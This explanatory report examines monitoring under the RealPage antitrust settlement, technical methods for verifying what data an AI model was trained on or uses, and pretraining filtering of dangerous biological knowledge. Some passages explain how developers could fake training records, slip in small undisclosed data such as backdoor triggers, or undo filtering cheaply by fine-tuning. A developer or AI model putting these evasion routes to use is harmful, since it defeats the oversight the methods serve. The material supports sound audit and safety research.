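| Who signs | Main statement | What the signer may not know |
|---|---|---|
| General counsel | RealPage has followed the rules on data and software features | What the code and training data contain |
| Compliance officer | RealPage has taken "reasonable steps" to follow the training rule | Whether those steps worked |
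| Pricing advisers | They have not passed on other owners' confidential data | How the software calculated the prices they discuss |

None of these people has to be an engineer who built the models. Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so a general counsel who honestly repeats an engineer's mistake hasn't committed it. The certificate is still useful because it gives the general counsel a strong personal reason to question the engineers and get their answers in writing. But like Clarifai's certificate about the OkCupid photos, it doesn't test anything. A better order would also require the engineer responsible for each model to sign.

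The compliance officer has to audit the software features and check that RealPage has removed borrowed data once a new building has two years of its own records. The judgment requires "bi-annual" audits, which could mean twice a year or every two years, though the yearly certificates suggest twice a year. It doesn't require the officer to audit the bans on using rivals' data at runtime and in training. The monitor does that, and after the monitor leaves, no one outside RealPage will check its compliance with those bans, its most important duties, unless the department decides to inspect.

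The officer, or someone else trained in antitrust law, must also attend RealPage's user meetings and report any forbidden discussion of prices within 30 days. This should discourage open coordination, but landlords can still talk privately outside the meetings.

Employees may be the best source of evidence. They can tell the monitor anything without reprisal, and RealPage must remind them of this every year. An engineer who knows about a second training run can report it even if it isn't in the logs.

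### Reports and sanctions

The monitor reports to the department every year, starting six months after the department approves the work plan. If the court had appointed a monitor on 18 May 2026, the day MLex reported that the court had approved the settlement, and everyone had used all the time allowed, the plan would have been ready in early July. The first report would then be due in early January 2027. No monitor's findings about RealPage appear to have been published by early December 2026.

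Even finished reports may stay secret, because the judgment allows the department to share them only within the federal executive branch, in legal proceedings or where the law requires it. That seems to rule out sharing them with the states that sued alongside the department. Someone could file a freedom of information request, but confidential business information has special protection. A public summary without trade secrets would let tenants and researchers see whether anyone had checked compliance with the data rules.

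If the department finds a breach, it can ask the court to hold RealPage in contempt. Courts normally require clear and convincing evidence of contempt, but RealPage agreed that the department need only show that a breach is more likely than not. For example, if 15 hours of computing are missing from the log and an engineer vaguely remembers an extra training run, a judge might think a breach 60 percent likely. The judge could then rule against RealPage, but probably couldn't under the usual standard. The lower standard makes incomplete records more useful as evidence, though it doesn't help the department detect breaches.

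The court can extend the judgment, and RealPage must pay the government's costs for any successful enforcement. For four years after the judgment expires, the department can still sue over an earlier breach and ask for at least four more years of compliance. That power will be of little use if RealPage has deleted its logs by then. The judgment sets no fixed fine for each breach, so RealPage can't know in advance what a violation would cost.

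### Agri Stats and the landlords

The U.S. Department of Justice's proposed Agri Stats judgment would last ten years, with a monitor for seven of them unless the department chooses a shorter period. RealPage's monitor serves only three of seven years, or four and a half with the full extension. Agri Stats' monitor also reports to the states that sued. If the monitoring does not secure compliance, the federal government or the states can ask the court for further measures.

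Agri Stats is easier to supervise than a company that recommends rents, because Agri Stats sells the data itself. A monitor or a customer can open a report and see whether it ranks processors or includes last week's costs, but neither can tell from a recommended rent of $2,100 what data went into it.

Before the subsidiary Express Markets reports prices for a new category of meat, it must also notify the monitor and the government. The category must include at least five processors, and customers other than meat processors must have asked for it. The federal government can block a category that doesn't qualify. RealPage has no similar duty to give notice before it starts using a new model, although that would be the best time to check the training data.

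Supervision of the landlords is lighter. Willow Bridge gets a monitor only if it uses an outside vendor's software without the required certificate, or if a court finds that it otherwise broke the judgment. The U.S. Department of Justice agreed to similar terms with Pinnacle. RealPage's software doesn't need a certificate, so for landlords that use it, RealPage's own monitor does most of the independent checking. For other software, the vendor's certification can substitute for a monitor.

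Willow Bridge's compliance officer must audit the staff who set rents and at least 12 randomly chosen employees who run properties. If 5 percent of those employees were trading confidential figures with competitors, the chance of picking at least one would be

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

It would rise to 84 percent over three years of fresh random samples. The officer would still have to find evidence in that person's messages, and phone calls may leave none.

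### Three orders that failed

Earlier orders against Twitter, Facebook and Ticketmaster show how long a breach can last.

| Order | Conduct | How it came to light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2011 | Used security contact details for advertising, 2013–2019 | Twitter disclosed it in October 2019 | $150 million penalty, May 2022 |
| Facebook, 2012 | Misled users about apps' access to their data | Press reports in 2015 and 2018 | $5 billion penalty, July 2019 |
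| Ticketmaster, 2010 | Allegedly pressured venues to use its ticketing service | Industry complaints and a federal investigation | Extended and strengthened, January 2020 |

An order barred Twitter from misleading people about how it protected their private information. Twitter nevertheless asked more than 140 million users for phone numbers or email addresses to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use those details to target ads at them. The penalty was about a dollar per user. An outside assessor reviewed Twitter's security programme every two years, but the public learned of the misuse from Twitter itself.

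Twitter's breach of its order is the closest parallel to RealPage, because both companies could lawfully collect the data for one purpose but not use it for another. A list of the systems that read the phone numbers Twitter collected for security would have included its advertising system.

Facebook also had an outside assessor, the accounting firm PwC, which found that the company's privacy controls were working adequately between February 2015 and February 2017. During that period, the Guardian revealed that Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data. The FTC did not confirm that it was investigating until March 2018, after a former Cambridge Analytica employee went to the press.

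Facebook had also used phone numbers that people provided for security to target advertising, which the FTC charged as a separate deception, not a breach of the 2012 order. Researchers including Piotr Sapiezynski exposed the practice in 2018. They gave Facebook a phone number only for security and found that advertisers could then use it to reach the account. Outsiders can sometimes detect a forbidden use if they can supply the data and observe the result.

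The 2019 settlement required Facebook's assessor to do its own sampling and testing instead of relying mainly on what managers said. In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of violating the new terms as well, citing weaknesses the assessor had found. Meta disputed the accusation.

A court can extend and strengthen a decree that is about to expire, as one did with the Ticketmaster decree, which did not concern data. The Justice Department accused the parent company, Live Nation, of repeated violations and went back to court about six months before the decree was due to end. The court extended it by five and a half years and added a monitor and an automatic $1 million penalty for each violation. In 2024 the department sued to break up the company.

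No outside monitor or assessor is known to have exposed any of the three original breaches. But these cases don't show how often monitors succeed, because they are famous failures, and a company may quietly correct a breach that a monitor catches early.

### Expiry and cost

If RealPage's monitor starts in July 2026, the three-year term will end nearly four years before the judgment does, so a company that wants to cheat can wait for the monitor to leave. The extra 18 months of monitoring don't have to follow immediately, so the Justice Department could save them for surprise inspections in later years.

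Monitors and their experts can be expensive, and a small company might find it cheaper to drop a pricing feature than to pay for supervision. The department leaves open the possibility of one monitor for both RealPage and the landlords, which would reduce costs and let the same person compare RealPage's records with the landlords'.

Watching rents costs less and depends less on the company's records. The American Antitrust Institute suggests looking at the gap between recommended and actual rents, because counting how often landlords accept a recommendation can understate its influence. A landlord who rejects a recommended increase may still raise the rent part of the way. Such a rise would give the monitor a reason to inspect prices in the landlord's city first, though it wouldn't prove that RealPage had used forbidden data.

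## Proving what data a model was trained on or uses

A monitor who reads a company's training log still has to trust whoever wrote it. Technical tests can reduce the need for that trust, but some claims are much easier to test than others. A newspaper may want to show that a developer trained a model on one of its articles. RealPage may want to show that a particular set of old leases produced its pricing model, and a regulator wants to know that RealPage used nothing else. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) draws similar distinctions in a plan for a public body that would license training data to AI developers.

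Ruling out other data is the hardest of these tasks. One clear trace is enough to show that a model learned from an article, and a checker can repeat the training to see whether a dataset produces the same weights. But nobody can test a model for a file they don't know exists. Most input restrictions depend on ruling out other data, because a company that breaks one will disclose the lawful data and hide the rest.

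### Testing for a single document

*Membership inference* is a statistical test of whether a particular item was in a model's training data. It works because models usually predict text they were trained on slightly better than similar text they were not trained on. Researchers measure this difference using the *loss*, a number that falls as predictions improve.

The simplest test flags any document with a low loss, but it produces many false alarms because some documents are easy to predict. For example, the invented rent formula perfectly fits a building with 3 empty flats and a rent of $2,050, although the company never had such a lease.

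A stronger test, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, allows for this by comparing the model with others like it:

1. The tester takes a large pool of documents, including the disputed one, and trains many *reference models*, each on a random half of the pool. About half of these models will have seen the disputed document.
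2. The tester records each reference model's loss on that document, separating the models that saw it from those that didn't.
3. The tester measures the suspect model's loss and calculates how likely that loss would be in each group.
4. The tester divides one likelihood by the other and flags the document if the ratio is high enough.

Suppose the loss averages 2.0 among the models that saw the document and 2.2 among the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. The suspect model's loss is 1.9. If the losses follow a bell curve, the ratio is

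e^(−(1.9 − 2.0)² ÷ 0.08) ÷ e^(−(1.9 − 2.2)² ÷ 0.08) = 2.7

The result is therefore 2.7 times as likely if the company used the document. That is some evidence, but far from proof.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran this test on an unusually large scale, training more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion weights and using 128 reference models for each main test. They scored the test by how often it ranks a random training document above a random document from outside the training data, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they trained models in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the best score was 0.699. The largest model scored 0.553.

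Repetition makes documents easier to detect. For a model with 44 million weights, the detection score rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers trained it twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. Longer documents and those used late in training also tended to be easier to detect. But many individual results could flip when the researchers changed the order of the data.

In one experiment, Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 documents that the test most strongly identified as training data. Only 713 were, so nearly three in ten accusations based on these results would have been false. Half the documents in the pool were training data, so choosing 1,000 at random would have found about 500. Training the method's 128 reference models also costs about 128 times as much as training the model under suspicion.

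### When most alarms are false

In practice, far fewer than half of the documents that an investigator checks may come from the training data. Suppose an investigator has 100,000 documents and the company used 1,000 of them. The test catches 10 percent of the documents that the company used and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It therefore raises 100 correct alarms and 990 false ones:

100 ÷ (100 + 990) = 9%

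If the company had used half of the documents, 91 percent of those flagged by the same test would be documents it had used. Baidoo and Diboo (2026) warn in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* that most of the documents flagged by a test with a high overall score can still be false positives when training data is a tiny share of what it examines. Carlini and colleagues recommend judging tests by the share of training documents they identify when they wrongly flag no more than 0.1 percent of other documents. If the test in the original example identified 10 percent of the training documents at that error rate, about half of the documents it flagged would be training data.

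Even the 9 percent test could help a monitor decide where to look. It narrows 100,000 documents to 1,090, and a flagged document is about nine times as likely as a random one to come from the training data. The monitor could then search the company's files for those documents, but shouldn't accuse anyone based on the test alone.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders can't know the rate of false alarms at all. To measure it, they would need to know how the model would have behaved if the developer had left the document out. They can't retrain the model to find out, because they don't have the rest of the training data and training another large model would cost too much.

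Researchers often use articles published after the developer finished collecting data as a substitute, because the model can't have trained on them. But these articles mention newer events, which alone may make them harder for the model to predict. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this problem but doesn't help with older articles. The developer may also have collected that newspaper's articles a year earlier than its other data.

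*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests for whether an item was in a model's training data also tend to flag items that closely resemble training items. A company on trial could use this to discredit an auditor. These false positives matter less if the order covers near-copies as well as exact ones.

Some newer tests need only a model's output. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gives a model the start of a document, asks it many times to continue, and measures how much of the real ending it reproduces. The test works on commercial models whose weights are secret, and it often performed as well as tests that need more access. However, it worked less well on newer models such as GPT-4o than on older ones, and being able to run a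 test without the weights doesn't show how often the test is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues' objection is convincing for outsiders testing large models, but it is weaker for a court's monitor who has the data and code for a small pricing model. The monitor could train the model a hundred times with the disputed records and a hundred times without them. The monitor might still learn little, because removing one lease from the training data may hardly change a model with few weights.

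### Whole datasets and planted markers

Signals that are too weak to settle one case can add up over many documents. Suppose training on an article lowers its loss by a tenth of the standard deviation between articles. A publisher compares the average loss of its published articles with that of an equal number of unpublished drafts. The table shows the expected gap in standard errors, which measure the typical size of a chance difference:

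| Documents in each group | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 7.1 |

Chance would almost never produce a gap of 7 standard errors. But editing could produce the same gap of 7.1 standard errors if it made the published articles easier to predict and lowered their loss by the same amount. A larger sample makes the tester more certain that the groups differ, but not that training caused the difference. Wu and Cao (2025) also warn in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* that irrelevant differences between the groups can cause false positives in tests of whole datasets.

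Even perfectly matched drafts may not be enough to prove that a model was trained on the published version, as Zhang and colleagues show with a hypothetical example. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. If a developer removed every passage of the books from its training data, the model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because the data would still include reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia entries written after the books were published.

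*Planted markers* avoid both problems. Before publishing a page, its owner picks a random string, such as a nine-digit number, and hides it where only software will read it. Later, the owner measures the model's loss on the marker and on a large sample of other strings that could have been picked. If the developer never used the marker, the chance that its loss falls in the lowest 1 percent is 1 percent. If the developer used none of three independently chosen markers, the chance that all three fall there and lead to a false accusation is one in a million.

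The owner has to plant markers before the developer collects the data, and the developer's filters may remove them. A model may also fail to memorize a string that appeared only once in its training data, so a poor rank doesn't prove that the developer didn't train on the data. If a language model developer is allowed to keep certain text but not train on it, an order could let the monitor add marked documents to that text. This is probably less useful for pricing software, because a program that outputs only a rent can't repeat a string.

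An owner can also watermark ordinary text by slightly favouring words from a secret, randomly chosen list. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that tests can detect such a watermark even when only 5 percent of a model's training text contains it. Chan and colleagues suggest that their public body could plant secret pairs of prompts and answers in the data it licenses. They aren't sure that anyone can make such pairs both reliable and hard to find. The pairs would also show only that the developer used the licensed data, not that it used no other data.

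If nobody planted anything in the data, the best evidence is a long, distinctive passage that the model reproduces from a short prompt. Plaintiffs in copyright cases have relied on such passages, which are very unlikely to appear by chance. But the passage doesn't show where the developer got it, because someone else may have copied it onto another website. Failing to extract a document is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Among the training documents that Hayes and colleagues had correctly identified, even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

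### Checking a record of the training

A cooperating developer can provide much better evidence. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a *proof of training data* as a procedure by which a developer convinces a checker that a stated dataset produced a given model. In the paper's version, which is not a mathematical proof, the developer hands over its data, code and intermediate results, and the checker tests them for signs of forgery.

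To commit to its training data, the developer calculates a *hash* of each document, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the document. It combines all the hashes with a number of its own choice to make a *seed*, which determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. If the developer later claims to have used a different dataset, the seed changes and the new order no longer matches the saved results. Deriving the weights and order from the seed also makes it hard to fake a run by choosing convenient starting weights or by designing data that leads to a particular model.

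*Saving checkpoints.* The developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, as developers of large models usually do anyway.

A checker can re-run segments of the training by loading one checkpoint, training it on the data that supposedly came next, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. Rounding differs slightly between runs, so the checker has to accept a small mismatch.

*Looking for temporary overfitting.* A model predicts data it has just read unusually well, and this advantage fades as training continues. The checker measures it with data that the developer held back from training:

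memorisation = average loss on held-back documents − loss on this document

If the held-back documents have an average loss of 3.0 and a document from the latest segment has a loss of 2.8, memorisation is 0.2. Memorisation should jump at the checkpoint right after the model read the document. If the developer invented the checkpoint, there is no jump. The checker only has to run the model, not train it. When run on 1 percent of the data, the new tests take about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training.

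Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on published checkpoints of other models with up to 1 billion. They also forged training records in several ways. When they joined two separate runs, the weights jumped abruptly at the join and the later model showed no sign of having memorized the earlier data. Artificial checkpoints that blended two models lacked the usual overfitting. The tests also detected signs that a model had not been trained on all the data it was supposed to be, even when only 5 percent was missing.

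Extra data was harder to detect. The overfitting test missed it, because a checker can't measure the loss on documents that the developer has hidden. Re-running a segment exposed the extra data, even when it was only 5 percent more text from a different source. Extra data can also cause an unusually large change in the weights, which helps the checker choose which segments to re-run. Without such a change, the checker has to choose them at random.

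Suppose the developer has falsified 0.1 percent of the segments. The chance that 1,000 random checks find at least one of them is

1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63%

It takes about 3,000 checks to reach a 95 percent chance of detection and 4,600 to reach 99 percent. These numbers hardly depend on how many segments there are, so checking a longer run with more segments takes a smaller share of the computation used to train the model. But the developer decides how many segments to falsify. If it hides forbidden data in only one of 100,000 segments, 1,000 checks have a 1 percent chance of finding it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect small additions, such as a few copyrighted works or the data for a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

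The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from data generated during training, because the developer can't commit to that data in advance. The checker must read the code as well as run it. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a dishonest developer could submit "training" code that copies finished weights out of the supposed data. Few companies want to hand over their data and weights, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes re-running parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust.

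For a simple model, even a complete re-run of the training may not prove what data was used. Other leases can produce the same weights as the rent company's confidential ones, so the company could hand over invented leases and every re-run would still reproduce the weights. The monitor would have to ask landlords whether the leases exist and whether the company had the right to use them.

### Training that anyone can repeat exactly

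If a checker has to tolerate small mismatches, a developer can hide small changes among them. Newer systems therefore make the calculations exactly repeatable.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes an audit system for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. The provider seals a record of every training step before the auditor chooses which steps to repeat, so the provider can't know in advance which ones will be checked. In a test on a model with 7 billion weights, a random audit of ten steps caught a false record. Making training exactly repeatable and keeping the records made it 13 to 50 percent slower at that size.

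Xia and colleagues also tried to choose better steps to check by focusing on unusual losses and large updates. In tests with known cheating, this cut the audit's running time by about half or two-thirds when the provider had used the wrong learning rate, which controls the size of each update. It made the audit 38 percent longer when the provider had skipped updates. A method that looks for one kind of cheating can waste time if the provider cheats in another way. *OVIG* (2026) also uses random replay, and pays the provider only if every sampled interval passes.

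These audits start from an existing model, so they don't show what its original developer trained it on. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, started from random weights and trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. They published all the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat any of the about 81,000 training steps on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the same numbers.

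If outsiders collectively checked every step, they could rule out undisclosed training between the random starting weights and the finished model, which is the hardest thing for a regulator to establish. This is much stronger evidence than a sample provides. But training was about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software, and few commercial developers would publish all their data.

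An exact replay also can't show how the data was produced. If the rent company's "area demand" column came from rivals' applications, the replay would confirm only that the model trained on that column. The same problem would arise with summaries of forbidden documents or text from a model exposed to them. Even harmless-looking data generated by one model can pass that model's traits to another trained on it. A checker therefore has to trace the data to its source as well as repeat the training.

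### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Secure hardware can be used to verify a calculation without revealing the data to the checker. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. In a process called *attestation*, the chip signs a fingerprint of the software inside, which lets a remote checker confirm what is running.

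For a long time, only ordinary processors had this protection. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says that training a large model entirely inside one is often impractical, so it sends the heavy work to an unprotected graphics processor and rechecks a random part of it. Nvidia's H100 and later chips extend the protection to graphics processors, which makes it possible to train models inside the protected environment, according to *PAL*M* (2026). The protection on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips includes encrypted links between processors, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). In *EnclaveX* (2026), attestation took only about 1.2 seconds on a machine with an H200 chip.

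The chip signs the software loaded at the start, not the data the software reads later, so the training program has to fingerprint every file and include the results in the signed record. The record must also begin with random weights. Otherwise the company could train on forbidden data elsewhere, load the resulting weights into the secure machine, and get a valid certificate for the last stage. Chips that occasionally recorded the weights in their memory could help expose such unreported runs, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that this was one to five years away.

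A *zero-knowledge proof*, which relies on mathematics instead of a chip maker, convinces a checker that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data in it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then ask further questions about the committed data. For example, a monitor could reliably check whether it contains any lease less than 12 months old without seeing the leases, provided the dates are accurate.

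The obstacle is the amount of computation required. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an older image classifier. At that rate, proving the 81,000 training steps of OPEN-1B one after another would take more than two years, and each step of a language model that size involves far more calculation than a step of VGG-11.

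*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) and *VeriLoRA* (2025) reduce the work by covering only fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also ties each training step to a dataset that the developer committed to in advance. This could suit a company that must keep certain records out of a fine-tuned product, but it doesn't show what data the original model was trained on.

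Liang and colleagues' own method is much faster. It takes 131 seconds to prove the main calculations for a model with 13 billion weights, and less than half a second to check the proof. But it proves only how well the finished model does on questions the auditor chooses. Despite the "proof of training" in its name, it doesn't show which dataset the developer used, so a regulator shouldn't accept it as evidence of that.

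### Testing what software uses at runtime

Runtime inputs are easier to test because an inspector can change them and see what happens. The inspector first has to make sure the test copy is the same software the company uses. Chan and colleagues suggest giving the approved model's hash to the cloud provider, which would refuse to run any other version. If the company uses its own computers, the inspector can send secret test questions to both the test copy and the company's live system and compare the answers.

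Logs should record each recommendation, the version of the software, and every value the software received. The inspector can then recalculate a random sample of the recommendations. Suppose the rent company has retrained its model on the landlord's own leases and says it has stopped looking up rivals' current rents. The log lists 3 empty flats and a recommended rent of $1,970, which is what the new formula gives. But the landlord's screen shows $2,060. The $90 difference means the log is incomplete or wrong, and using the old lookup would produce exactly that difference. The inspector needs the landlord's copy to discover this, because the values in the log are consistent with each other.

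*Removing a variable* shows whether the software depends on it. The inspector runs the same request with and without the rivals' data:

effect = recommendation with the data − recommendation without it

An effect of $90 shows that the software uses the data, but an effect of zero is harder to interpret. If another program turns rivals' applications into "area demand" every night, cutting the connection at noon won't change that day's price. In that case, the inspector has to cut the data off at its source, clear any stored copies and let the nightly program run again. Some software also breaks down or substitutes a default when a value is missing, so replacing the data with realistic values from another day is often better than removing it.

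*Paired test cases* do this systematically by changing one value and holding everything else constant. If the inspector raises the rivals' average from $2,150 to $2,350 and the recommendation rises by $100, the software gives that average a weight of one half. The test cases should cover unusual situations, because a program might use rivals' data only when a building is nearly full. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so the inspector has to repeat each case many times and compare the average answers.

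The same method can show whether a lender's software uses sex directly. The inspector submits an application twice, changing only the applicant's sex. This won't reveal proxies for sex, such as the applicant's job or shopping habits, because they stay the same in both applications. To find those, the inspector has to compare results for realistic groups of men and women. If the company won't reveal its model's weights, Liang and colleagues' method could help. The company commits to the model before the inspector chooses the test cases, so it can't adjust the model to pass. It then proves the difference in the model's loss between the groups.

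None of these runtime tests show what the company trained the model on, so a model that learned from rivals' leases can still pass all of them.

| Claim | Access the checker needs | Convincing evidence | Main remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer used this marked text | The model's loss on chosen strings | The random marker ranks far above the alternatives | A poor rank doesn't show that the developer left the text out |
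| The developer used this unmarked text | The model's answers | A long, distinctive passage from a short prompt | The developer may have found the text elsewhere |
| This dataset produced the model | Data, code, checkpoints and suitable hardware | Commitments made before training, and successful random re-runs | Small changes can escape the sample |
| The developer used nothing else | A record of every step from random weights, and the sources of the data | A complete replay, or secure hardware or a proof that covers every step | Someone may have made the stated data from forbidden data |
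| The company runs the approved model | The running system, or a cloud provider that can check it | A matching hash or attestation | Another system may change the result afterwards |
| The software doesn't use this data at runtime | A test copy, the data pipeline, logs and customers' records | No effect in paired tests or after removal at the source, and logs that match real outputs | Rare conditions and proxies |

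## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

Proof that a developer left certain data out of a model is useful only if leaving it out changes what the model can do. In a pricing case, an authority can estimate the change by rerunning the software. With the most advanced AI models, the concern is usually a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. The material from which a model learns such an ability may be scattered through billions of web pages, textbooks and scientific papers.

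A developer can remove this material before *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Researchers call this *pretraining data filtering*. It avoids the main weakness of removing knowledge after training, which is that the knowledge often remains in the weights. In experiments so far, filtering has worked well for factual knowledge and much less well for skills such as programming. It is also easier to undo than the early results suggested.

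### How a filter works

Filters usually work in stages because having a large model read every document would be expensive. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for biology text that might be relevant to weapons.

The first stage of filtering used a list of technical terms that a language model had picked out from about 24,000 scientific documents on the subject. A simple program searched the training data for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92 percent of the total, stayed in the training data without further checks. This stage took very little compute.

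A *classifier*, a small model that estimates how likely a document is to be about the unwanted subject, then scores the rest. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on nearly 200,000 labelled examples. The score depends on the whole text, so a school biology lesson that contains two of the listed words can stay in the training data. The developer then removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. The whole process took a day and a half on 80 processors, and the classifier used less than 1 percent as much computation as training the main model.

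A filter can miss unwanted documents and remove harmless ones. *Recall* is the share of unwanted documents that the filter catches, and *precision* is the share of removed documents that were unwanted. Lowering the threshold for removal raises recall but usually reduces precision. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter with 98 percent recall and 44 percent precision, which removed over 8 percent of the training data. If a filter with those rates removed 80,000 documents from a collection of 1 million, it would catch 35,200 unwanted documents, miss about 700 and discard 44,800 harmless ones.

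Many of the harmless documents that a filter removes will come from neighbouring subjects, such as vaccine research, in which users want the model to do well. The dangerous documents that the filter misses matter too, because a capable model may learn a fact from a few mentions.

### Models that never read the biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and each on 550 billion tokens. They used unfiltered data for one model and filtered data for the others. The strictest filter used only the word list and removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents.

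The researchers tested the models with public multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46 percent by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model rates each answer separately without seeing the others.

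On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering also lowered scores on the multiple-choice version, though by less than the best safeguards applied after training. Scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. To simulate this, the researchers trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subject, over about 10,000 steps. The models were substantially resistant to this training for up to 10,000 steps, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within several hundred.

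The researchers also fine-tuned the models on harmless text from Wikipedia. The safeguards added after pretraining quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject didn't change. Businesses often fine-tune open models for ordinary purposes and could accidentally disable a weaker safeguard.

The cost of running 10,000 steps is not much of a barrier. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing time to reverse the filtering would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

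They expect collecting the data to be the harder part. The test and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make, and a good collection of documents for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. The $100 estimate assumes the attacker already has such a collection. If that is right, filtering protects mainly against people who couldn't recognise or gather the missing material themselves. A knowledgeable model would help these people most, so the protection is worth having even though a well-equipped laboratory could get around it.

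The researchers also tried adding false information about the filtered subject to the training data. This gave no clear extra protection, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The models may have learned enough of the subject's vocabulary from the documents to guess better.

### Removing words instead of documents

An almost entirely harmless document can still contain a few sentences that teach a model something unwanted. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in the English documents it was trained on. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. If an article about farming mentions a vaccine, their filter can remove the mention and leave the rest.

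In one experiment, researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. In one version of the method, the model can read the medical words as context but doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces the words, so the model never sees them. The second version had the stronger effect.

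The two researchers calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. When they filtered out whole documents, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. When they used placeholders instead, it did only as well as one trained with one seven-thousandth. The second figure is probably an extrapolation, because training the largest model took only about 900 times as much computation as training the smallest, assuming that the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size.

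Other tests support the main finding. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one answered a health question with "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Removing tokens slightly reduced performance in biology but had no noticeable effect in more distant subjects.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Both filtered and unfiltered models got better at the forbidden subject as they grew, but the filtered models improved more slowly. A very large filtered model could still be better at the subject than a small unfiltered one, so a regulator who wants to keep a dangerous ability below a fixed level has to test the finished model.

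Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their models on medical text. For the largest model, undoing the placeholder method took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading unlearning method. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. The filters may partly explain the difference, since O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, whereas Rathi and Radford balanced the risk of removing too much against the risk of removing too little. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can filter well if the developer lowers the threshold for removing text and has enough computing power for pretraining.

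A model trained without material on a subject may fail to recognise questions it should refuse. In Rathi and Radford's tests, the model trained with placeholders learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models also had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer that filtered out both would find it hard to make the model refuse questions about only one.

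### Biological models and the price of recovery

Some models that worry biologists are trained on biological sequences instead of text. A protein language model learns from the amino acid sequences of proteins and can then predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Such models help researchers develop medicines but might also help someone design a dangerous virus. They are small, and their developers usually publish the weights.

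Filtering is the usual safeguard for these models, according to Maiwald and colleagues. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. This made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but had little effect on its predictions for other proteins.

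Other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes that its developers had excluded, which improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. But they had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much ability the filter had removed or how much the fine-tuning had restored.

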